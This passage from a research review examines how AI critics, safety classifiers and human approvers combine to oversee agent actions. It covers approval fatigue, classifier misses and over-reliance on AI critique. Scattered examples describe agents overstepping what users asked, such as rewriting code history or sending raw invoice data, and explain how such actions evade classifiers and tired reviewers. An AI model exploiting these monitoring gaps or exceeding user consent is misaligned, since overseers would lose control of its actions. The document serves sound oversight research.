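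These experiments are weak evidence of how much a few human corrections improve delegated work. The larger gains came when models played the user, and the real people had no preferences of their own. Neither experiment involved a negotiation or the division of a budget, where the right result depends on what the person wants. Dizon and colleagues studied real people with an assistant, but varied how much people delegated rather than how often people corrected the assistant.

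A better test would give people tasks whose results matter to them, such as buying shoes with their own money. Researchers could randomly assign each person to have no contact with the agent, give it one sentence at the start, or make up to three corrections during the run. They could then measure how satisfied each person was, how much time they spent, and whether they returned the shoes.

### Corrections that don't take effect

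A good correction helps only if the person makes it and the agent applies it properly. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. The study had no group without corrections, so it can't show how much corrections helped, but it does show several ways they can fail.

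Participants often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a preference, and many found this easy. Ten of the 12 also changed something during the run, with mixed results. One complained that the agent seemed to follow a fixed course and didn't adapt when the participant added an option. Four noticed an error too late and wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there.

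Four participants wanted approval prompts to offer a third choice besides yes and no, so that they could tell the agent what to do instead. Half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted prompts for payments.

Some participants noticed a fault and let it stand. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought that was good enough. Another realised that the aquarium prices didn't come from the official website and decided to trust them anyway. This is often sensible for a low-stakes task, but it means the number of corrections understates the number of errors people notice.

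When a person corrects a fact, the agent also has to change everything that depends on it. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests this with scientific manuscripts. Suppose an author changes the number of patients in a study from 400 to 40. The agent should also change a later sentence that calls the study large, even though it doesn't contain the number. Even the strongest system missed about 30% of the difficult changes of this kind. The author can make the correction quickly, but would still need to reread every claim that depends on it.

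## Rules for combining critic and human

A system needs a rule for combining the judgments of its critic and its user when they disagree, which can happen in two ways. Suppose the traveller would gladly pay an extra $60 for a direct daytime flight. If the agent proposes the 3 pm flight for $460, the critic objects because the fare is over her limit, but she would accept it. If the agent proposes the 11 pm flight for $340, the critic approves and she objects. The table shows what happens to both bookings under five rules.

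| Rule | $460 flight: critic objects, she approves | $340 night flight: critic approves, she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Either may block | Blocked | Blocked |
| Both must agree to block | Booked | Booked |
| Critic first, with escalation | Goes to her, so booked | Booked without asking her |
| Routing by confidence | Blocked if the critic is confident | Booked if the critic is confident |
| Both advise, her word prevails | Booked | Blocked |

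The last rule gives her what she wants both times, but only if she looks at both bookings. The other rules are worth considering because people often approve things without looking.

### Either may block

Under this rule, an action goes ahead only if neither the critic nor the person objects, so a dangerous action gets through only if both miss it. Suppose the critic misses 10% of dangerous actions and the person misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 3% of them (0.10 × 0.30). But the rule also stops more harmless actions than either reviewer would alone. If the critic wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions and the person 5%, together they stop about 7%.

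In practice, errors can overlap, and a study Anthropic published in August 2026 can be used to calculate by how much. In Claude Code's auto mode, the critic is a classifier that allows or blocks each action, so the user doesn't have to approve commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands. It reports the two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

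| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either could block a command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points.

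If the errors had been independent, people would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught 6, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier probably looked harmless to people too. But people added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands overall. Even if they had caught 16 of the misses, the combined catch rate would have risen to only 90.5%.

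Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

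Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear less often and involve choices they care about, or plans may need changing more often than single commands do.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command would not have hurt them. They didn't know the study was about approvals, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more trusting. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how well an engineer would protect her own company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

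The company also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

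### A better approval prompt

People can catch more problems if the approval prompt shows them the information they need to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine because the tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the prompt doesn't mention that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

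Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
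| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt includes the user's restriction and the fact that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, without labelling this a violation, so the person still has to judge whether it is one. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The extra benefit of organising it is uncertain, because after adjustment the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

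Even the volunteers with the plainest prompt refused 45% of unsafe actions, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half the actions they saw were unsafe, so they had grounds to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, compared with about 14 minutes for the short ones, so a system that relies on careful answers can't request many of them.

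The software behind the last prompt could also block actions itself. In a separate test without people, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If its errors were independent of the volunteers' errors, the two together would miss about 3% of violations (0.108 × 0.242). The errors probably aren't independent, because the software also writes the summary that the person reads. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, but in real use a violation that the software missed wouldn't appear in the summary.

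### Both must agree to block

Requiring both the critic and the human to object makes false alarms rarer, because both have to make the same mistake, but either one can let a dangerous action through. In Anthropic's study, 137 commands (13.0%) were blocked by both the testers and the classifier, which is slightly worse than the testers alone and far worse than the classifier alone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, with measurements, of this trade-off between two AI checks. An earlier version of the classifier began with a quick yes-or-no filter that was biased towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the same model reviewed it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the software blocked the action only if the second review also flagged it.

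On 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's employees, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. Both checks used the same model and read the same text, so the trade-off could be quite different with a person and a critic.

This rule makes more sense for critique that could spoil good work. Suppose a critic recommends that the agent rewrite a finished report. If the agent does so only when the user agrees, she can protect a good report from bad advice. In the earlier break-even formula, critique would then spoil fewer successes, but it would also repair fewer failures if she rejected useful advice. The rule helps if she can tell good advice from bad, and a delay is acceptable because the unrevised report does no harm while she decides.

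### Critic first, then a person

A critic can also handle most cases itself and escalate the ones it can't settle. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, define such a critic formally. Their system, MAKA, recommends small adjustments to the machining of titanium rotor blades. The critic computes

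(dₜ, aₜ₊₁, q̃ₜ₊₁, sₜ⁺) = π(qₜ, yₜ, sₜ)

where π is the critic's decision rule, qₜ the user's request, yₜ the proposed answer and sₜ the current state of the work. The decision dₜ is "accept", "revise" or "escalate". For a revision, aₜ₊₁ is the agent that should do it and q̃ₜ₊₁ is its new instruction. The updated state is sₜ⁺.

The critic accepts an answer only if it passes four checks:

- The answer addresses the request.
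- Every number comes from a recorded tool output.
- Every claimed machining constraint cites evidence that the system retrieved.
- The adjustment is physically plausible and within safety limits.

A limit L on the number of reviews prevents endless revision. If an answer still fails after the critic has reviewed the request L times (for example, L = 3), it must go to a person. The person receives the proposed recommendation, the failed checks and a list of the minimum extra information the system needs. She can override the critic, and the system records the override.

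When the critic accepts a recommendation, a person still reviews it before anyone uses it on a machine.

Hoang and colleagues compared 450 pairs of runs, one with the critic and one without. In most pairs, they removed some hints about which tools the system needed. With the critic, the average score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.29 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary tools. They didn't measure how well people handled the escalated cases, or whether the final human review caught anything.

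In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's software switches to manual approval, or ends the run if the agent is working in the background with nobody to ask. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average, so a session that reaches the limit has probably run into a real problem or one harmless action that the classifier keeps misjudging.

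Asking a person only when the critic objects can't catch what the critic misses, such as the night flight. It can also let through dangerous actions that the critic caught. If that person has the final say, the system blocks an action only when both object, which is the same rule as requiring agreement. The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. A warning from the classifier would probably have made them more careful, but the study didn't test this.

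Auto mode limits the problem by sending most objections back to the agent instead of to a tired user. It also never approves some actions, such as sending private code or secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

The classifier's misses suggest that doubt about the user's consent is another good reason to escalate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then overwrites the history of the code, which she never mentioned. Only she knows for certain whether she meant that, and she could easily say. A system that asks the user when consent is doubtful would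 use people where they have an advantage over the critic.

### How much to escalate

More escalation puts more dangerous actions in front of a person, but it may also make her less likely to notice them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

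r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of cases she has reviewed and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes up to the 25th case. Her reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per case, reaching 60% at the 45th and never dropping below 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to her |
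|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, asking the human about everything is always worse than asking about less. Turan points out that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The best shares of actions to ask about are also no guide for real products, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block, while most actions in normal work are harmless.

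Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with real people. Suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous actions when she gets few prompts and 5% when she gets many, and that the number of prompts causes the whole difference. If a filter cuts prompts enough for her to catch 17% of the dangerous actions she sees, it could hide up to 70% of all dangerous actions from her without lowering the number she catches, because 0.30 × 17% is about 5%. Even a mediocre filter would meet that standard. But both catch rates are so low that showing her fewer prompts isn't enough, and the system would still need a critic that can block actions itself.

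### Routing by confidence

Under routing, the critic and the person never overrule each other, because only one of them decides each case. Suppose the AI would normally judge all N cases, and the system sends k of them to people instead. Accuracy then changes by

(k / N) · (h − a)

where h and a are the human and AI accuracy on those k cases. People can be worse than the AI overall and still improve the result, as long as they do better on the cases they receive.

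Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences. Their AI rater searched the web and judged 50 times whether each one was accurate. Its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the most common one. If its confidence was above 62%, the AI's rating stood, and otherwise people decided by majority vote. The figures for the confident cases follow from the other two rows.

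| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised accuracy to 89.3%, better than either the AI or people alone, which is a modest degree of complementarity. The formula gives the gain as 280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points. Even if people had judged all 280 routed sentences perfectly, the gain would have been only 5.8 points.

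Routing never sent most of the remaining errors to a person, because it skipped sentences where the AI was confident. Those sentences contained about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, or more than half. The night flight gets through for the same reason.

The 1.6-point gain may be slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the threshold and measure the gain. However, a range of thresholds beat the AI alone. Routing reached 90.3% when more practised raters later judged the same sentences, but this didn't test it on new material.

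The human votes also combined an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, whereas an agent usually has one user. In a later round, individual raters without AI help were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. At that accuracy, the gain would be about 1.3 points. AI assistance for raters can improve or worsen the results, as the next section describes.

The traveller could do much better than these raters on questions about her own preferences, but only if the system sends her those questions.

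*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes routing requests by type of task, regardless of the AI's confidence in a particular answer. The method sorts requests into 30 types using past comparisons of two models' answers. If human raters often called the answers a tie for a given type, the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that audits the work. The user can see and change the task type before work starts.

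Gu treats frequent ties as a sign of uncertainty, but raters may also call a tie because both answers to an easy question are good. The proposal includes no test with users.

### Asking about one part of a decision

A router usually sends a whole case to one judge, but a person may need to answer only one question about it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) works out which questions to ask people. An AI assesses every factor in a decision, and people assess only a few of them. The aim is to predict the final outcome as accurately as possible from both sets of assessments.

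In the simplest version, the value of asking about a single factor j is

Rⱼ = βⱼ² · Var(Hⱼ⊥)

Here, Hⱼ⊥ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's assessments can't predict, and Var is how much that part varies from case to case. The coefficient βⱼ measures how strongly it is related to the outcome. A question is therefore worth asking a human only if the AI can't predict the answer and the answer is related to the outcome.

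Suppose a travel system must choose one question to ask its customers. The AI can read the fare exactly, so the variance for price is 0 and asking about it is pointless. Customers' taste in airline meals is hard to predict, with a variance of 1, but it has little effect on which flight they want. If its β is 0.2, the value of asking is 0.04. Their feelings about night flights have a variance of 0.5 and a β of 2, which gives a value of 2, so the system should ask about night flights.

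A simple correction can fix the AI's ratings, however large the error, if they rise and fall with people's opinions. For example, if the AI rates every flight one point too comfortable, software can subtract the point without asking anyone. No simple correction will help if the AI gives every flight the same rating while people's opinions vary.

Tan and colleagues applied this to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and predicted each paper's average score on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5-mini's assessments alone, the average error was about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI.

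The three aspects were the same for every paper: the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance. A fixed list therefore worked as well as the formula, once somebody knew which aspects to include. Asking about the aspects where the AI and people seemed most likely to disagree worked much worse. With two questions, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than with the formula. Systems that escalate wherever they expect disagreement could have the same problem, since many disagreements don't affect the outcome.

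In this experiment, a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and no reviewers answered questions. The old reviews included the ones whose scores the model was predicting. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. This check makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't show that the method would save time or lead to better decisions.

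The formula can also overlook rare but serious issues. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so human judgements on it hardly varied and the method never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always review such factors, regardless of the formula's output, and that a person makes the final decision.

### Both advise, and the person's word prevails

The critic and the person can both send messages to the agent, and the agent follows the person if the messages conflict. This arrangement suits matters of preference, such as the traveller's dislike of night flights.

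Letting the person overrule the critic works less well when she is wrong about a fact. Suppose she rejects the $385 flight because she thinks it lands after noon on Friday, but the critic finds that it lands on Thursday evening. Booking the flight without asking her would ignore her decision, but if the agent says nothing and drops it, she loses the best flight. The agent should tell her the arrival time, let her decide again, and follow that decision.

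The agent has to work out how much a user's approval covers. "Yes, book it" may mean one flight or the whole trip. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages alongside the agent's actions, so a clear instruction can change its verdict, but it sometimes treats a vague request as permission. When Anthropic tried a version that couldn't read those messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

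Products differ in how much feedback they let a person give. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval prompts in agent software. Some prompts, including the default in Manus, a general-purpose agent, offer only "allow" and "deny". Devin, a coding agent, lets users attach comments or changes when they review its plan. A person can overrule the critic with "deny" alone but needs a comment to explain why.

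This rule relies heavily on the person, and the Plan-Then-Execute experiment showed that people's edits can damage a correct plan. A system could therefore give the person the final decision on preferences and spending, but require a separate confirmation for anything that fails a reliable check, such as a double booking.

### Testing the two channels together

No published experiment seems to compare the same agent on the same tasks when it works alone, with a critic, with a human and with both. Among the nearest studies, Panigrahi and colleagues compared different positions for a critic but had no human condition. Hoang and colleagues built both critic and human channels but measured only the critic, while Hossain and colleagues tested their software and their volunteers separately. Jain and colleagues compared AI, people and a combination of the two, but on single sentences, where one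 judgement can't change what happens next. Anthropic's overlap figures come from people and a classifier that judged the same commands without seeing each other's answers.

With all four conditions, researchers could calculate

I = S_both − S_critic − S_human + S_alone

where each S is a success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time alone, 60% with a critic, 62% with a human and 65% with both. Then I is −7 points, which means that the critic and the human partly fix the same failures. The combination is still the best of the four, but it beats the human alone by only 3 points, and that may not justify running the critic as well.

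A difference that small is hard to detect. With success rates near 50%, an experiment needs about 390 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and more than 4,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Researchers could reduce the number of runs by using the same tasks in every condition, but they would need different people in each condition, because anyone who has already seen a task knows where the agent goes wrong.

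The experiment should also record how much time people spend and how often they stop correct work. Otherwise a rule that requires human review of everything could look better than it is. Researchers would also have to decide whether the person sees the critic's verdict before giving her own. If she does, she may notice problems she would have missed, or she may repeat the critic's mistakes.

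## When overseers trust AI critique too much

People can give up a right answer because a critic objects, as the language models that Ming and colleagues tested did. Suppose the agent proposes the 11 am flight, and the critic misreads the arrival time and objects that the flight reaches Boston after noon on Friday. The traveller could check this in a few seconds, but she may take the critic's word for it and tell the agent to find another flight.

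### Measuring over-reliance

Counting how often people go along with wrong advice overstates how much they overtrust AI, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, raters who never saw the AI's verdicts still gave wrong ratings 38.5% of the time on sentences that the AI had got wrong, probably because sentences that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

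A better method is to compare people who have AI help with people who don't, separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Jain and colleagues say that people over-rely on the AI if they do worse with its help than without it on the cases it gets wrong. They measure the opposite error, under-reliance, by how often people with help are still wrong when the AI is right.

The two kinds of case add up to the overall effect of the help. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, g the gain in human accuracy on those cases, and l the loss on the others. Accuracy then changes by

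a · g − (1 − a) · l

If an AI is right 60% of the time, and its help adds 10 points when it is right and subtracts 15 when it is wrong, the average change is zero. People changed a lot of their answers because of the AI, but someone who looked only at the average would conclude that they had ignored it.

Researchers can find out which individuals were misled, which comparing groups can't show, by asking each person for an answer, showing her the advice and asking again. The share of right answers that people abandon after wrong advice directly measures over-reliance. Ming and colleagues tested language models this way. But people who have already committed to an answer may resist advice more than a reviewer who sees the critique straight away.

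### Early critics for human reviewers

OpenAI tested AI critics as assistants for human reviewers before agents were in common use. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. They asked reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary of some aspect of a longer text. Some reviewers worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from the model, each with the model's predicted helpfulness score, and could click to add any of them to their list.

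Reviewers with the model's help listed about 50% more faults. Some of these could have been false faults that reviewers accepted from the model, so Saunders and colleagues included summaries in which the writer had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether the reviewers' other objections were valid, and accepted 73% of those made alone and 71% of those made with help.

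By that measure, the help didn't make reviewers noticeably less careful. But they listed more objections in total, so the number of invalid ones probably rose too. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and if the 73% and 71% apply to the same summaries, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was built on GPT-4 and reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had put there on purpose:

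1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs, and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one found the known bug, whether it invented any others, and how good it was overall.
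3. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and further training made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that this model scored highly.

The known bug gives raters something definite to look for. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary code with no bug specified, they often disagreed about which was better.

McAleese and colleagues then tested whether CriticGPT helped human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. In the assisted condition, they opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but edited comments less often and seldom added their own.

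In one published example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and checked this by testing whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the test. It also wrote that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which greatly overstated a minor point. A careful reviewer would keep the first comment and delete the second.

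Other contractors compared the finished reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred reviews by a person with CriticGPT to reviews by a person alone 60.4% of the time, and reviews by CriticGPT alone to reviews by a person alone 62.8% of the time, so adding a person to CriticGPT didn't make its reviews more popular. Reviews by people with CriticGPT also covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, but no more than reviews by CriticGPT alone.

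The person helped by reducing false alarms. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than the reviews people wrote alone. The reviewers therefore removed some of the critic's bad comments and let others through. This looks like over-reliance, but McAleese and colleagues didn't separate the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong, so the size of the effect is unknown.

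Another of their results is ambiguous for the same reason. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, a second person rated a "flawless" answer that poorly 6% of the time. CriticGPT had probably found real errors that the first rater missed. But the 24% covers only the answers it criticized, and some people may have agreed because the critique was persuasive.

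In a further experiment, McAleese and colleagues used automated tests to determine which solutions were correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspected that it couldn't find the bugs in these solutions, which were hard enough to fool people.

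### Which kinds of help mislead people

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's output cause over-reliance. They used the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about in their routing experiment. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, so raters had many chances to be misled.

The AI searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups, each of about 72 people, rated sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table compares their accuracy with that of the group that had no help. "Higher" and "lower" mean the difference was statistically significant.

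| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotes | higher | no clear change |
| Quotes and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | higher | lower |
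| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | higher | lower |
| Two opposed cases, one for each verdict | no clear change | no clear change |

Over-reliance was clear in three groups, all of which saw the AI's verdict together with something that supported it. Raters who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, but the difference could have been chance.

Seeing quotes, reasoning and a verdict from the AI raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, these raters were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help on the same sentences.

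At those rates, this kind of help improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Here it was right slightly more often than that, and the small overall gain could have been due to chance. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a gain of about 12 points, so showing a verdict can be worthwhile when the AI is usually right. But on the sentences where the AI was very confident, it did better alone than people did with any form of help, so there was little reason to ask them.

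Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw the quotes were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Both figures are higher than for raters without help, although the second difference is too small to be reliable. (Jain and colleagues also give 69.3% as the overall accuracy without help, the figure in the previous section, but only 67.3% fits their separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.)

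The quotes may not have misled people because raters had to reach their own conclusion, and because the quotes could be accurate and relevant even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Software had checked that each quote came word for word from a search result, but nothing checked the AI's reasoning. Jain and colleagues point out that this complicates their measure of over-reliance, which counts the AI as wrong whenever its verdict is wrong, even if the evidence it shows is good.

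The raw search results probably contained much of the same information, but they didn't help, and people took the longest with them. The AI seems to be useful because it selects the relevant quotes. Similarly, a critic could show the traveller the arrival time from the airline's record next to her deadline. If it only writes "This flight arrives too late", she has to trust it or look up the time herself.

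### How practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings per sentence from people who saw the search results and quotes. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's own ratings for all the other sentences gave a total accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

The extra two points may not have come from the quotes, though. The round with quotes was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters were less practised. In a later round, practised raters worked with and without quotes during the same period, and total accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without.

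The next table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | Earlier round | Later round, practised raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | no clear difference from no help |
| Everything, including verdict and confidence | no clear difference from no help | 70.0% |

Practised raters did significantly worse with the AI's full output than alone, which fits the break-even formula for agents. By the later round, unassisted raters scored almost 14 points higher than the AI on these sentences, so deferring to it was a worse choice than before.

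Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unassisted accuracy to practice. They compared successive groups from one pool rather than following individuals, so accuracy could also have risen partly because better raters were more likely to return. Either way, a company that tests its critic on new reviewers could find that it helps, then keep using it after it starts to do harm. Repeating the test every few months, with some reviewers working without the critic, would reveal the change.

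### Whether oversight erodes skill

These raters seem to have become more skilled, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the skills people need to do it.

Relying on AI critique could plausibly weaken an overseer's own judgment. An engineer who spends her days approving an agent's code writes less of her own, and writing code is partly how she learned to recognise bad code. If her judgment gets worse, she has more reason to trust the critic, and then she gets even less practice at finding errors herself. As the agent improves, she also sees fewer errors to learn from.

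But the experiments in this section can't test this prediction, because it is about months or years of work. Jain and colleagues' raters worked in sessions of one to three hours. Many had also checked facts without AI help, and some had practised on other teams' tasks. Their improvement suggests that people get better at checking facts when they do the checking themselves, but we can learn little from it about people who mostly read an AI's verdict and click "approve".

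Researchers could directly test whether using an AI critic erodes reviewers' own ability to find errors. They would give two groups the same reviewing job for several months, one with a critic and one without. They would then take the critic away and compare how many planted errors each group found with how many it had found at the start. If only the group that had used the critic got worse, that would be good evidence of erosion.

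In the meantime, an employer could have overseers review some cases without AI, including a few with known errors. This precaution would be cheap, keep overseers in practice, and provide the unassisted results needed to measure over-reliance.

### Two suggestions instead of one verdict

Fact-checking single sentences is a narrow test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions that also covered expert knowledge, long documents, puzzles and detecting deception. On the questions where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

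| | People alone | People with two suggestions | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points | +5.8 to +29.0 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points | −2.2 to +12.7 |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance because people gained a lot when the AI was right and had no significant gain when it was wrong. They also report that people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. Those who did so were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. (Adopting a suggestion could still lead to a right answer because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.)

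People with suggestions did no worse than people without them on the questions the AI got wrong, and may have done slightly better, so they weren't over-relying on the AI by Jain and colleagues' test. Help from an AI will naturally be more useful when the AI is right, and the difference between 17.4 and 5.3 points could be partly chance, since the two intervals overlap. Comparing people who adopted a suggestion with people who rejected it also gives weak evidence, because people who already knew the answer would be more likely to reject a wrong suggestion.

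On some individual questions, most people were right alone but wrong after they saw the AI's suggestions. These included questions about humour, where people may understand the context better than the AI, and tedious logic problems, where a suggestion offers a way to avoid the work. People were more likely to use the AI well when a suggestion was easy to check. For example, it might point to a detail they had missed in a long text, which they could then look up.

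The study also found under-reliance, with most people sometimes choosing a wrong answer when the correct one was on the screen. They tended to fixate on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. An overseer who dismisses a correct warning makes the same kind of mistake. If the traveller has seen several bad objections from her critic, she may stop reading them and miss the one about the fare.

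Removing the AI's verdict can make raters wrong more often on cases the AI judged correctly. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw only quotes were wrong on 20.7% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with about 14% for those who also saw its reasoning and verdict. Whether to show the verdict depends on how often the AI is right and which mistake does more harm. If missing a warning could lead to a deleted database and a false warning would only cause a short delay, it may be reasonable to show the verdict and accept some over-reliance.

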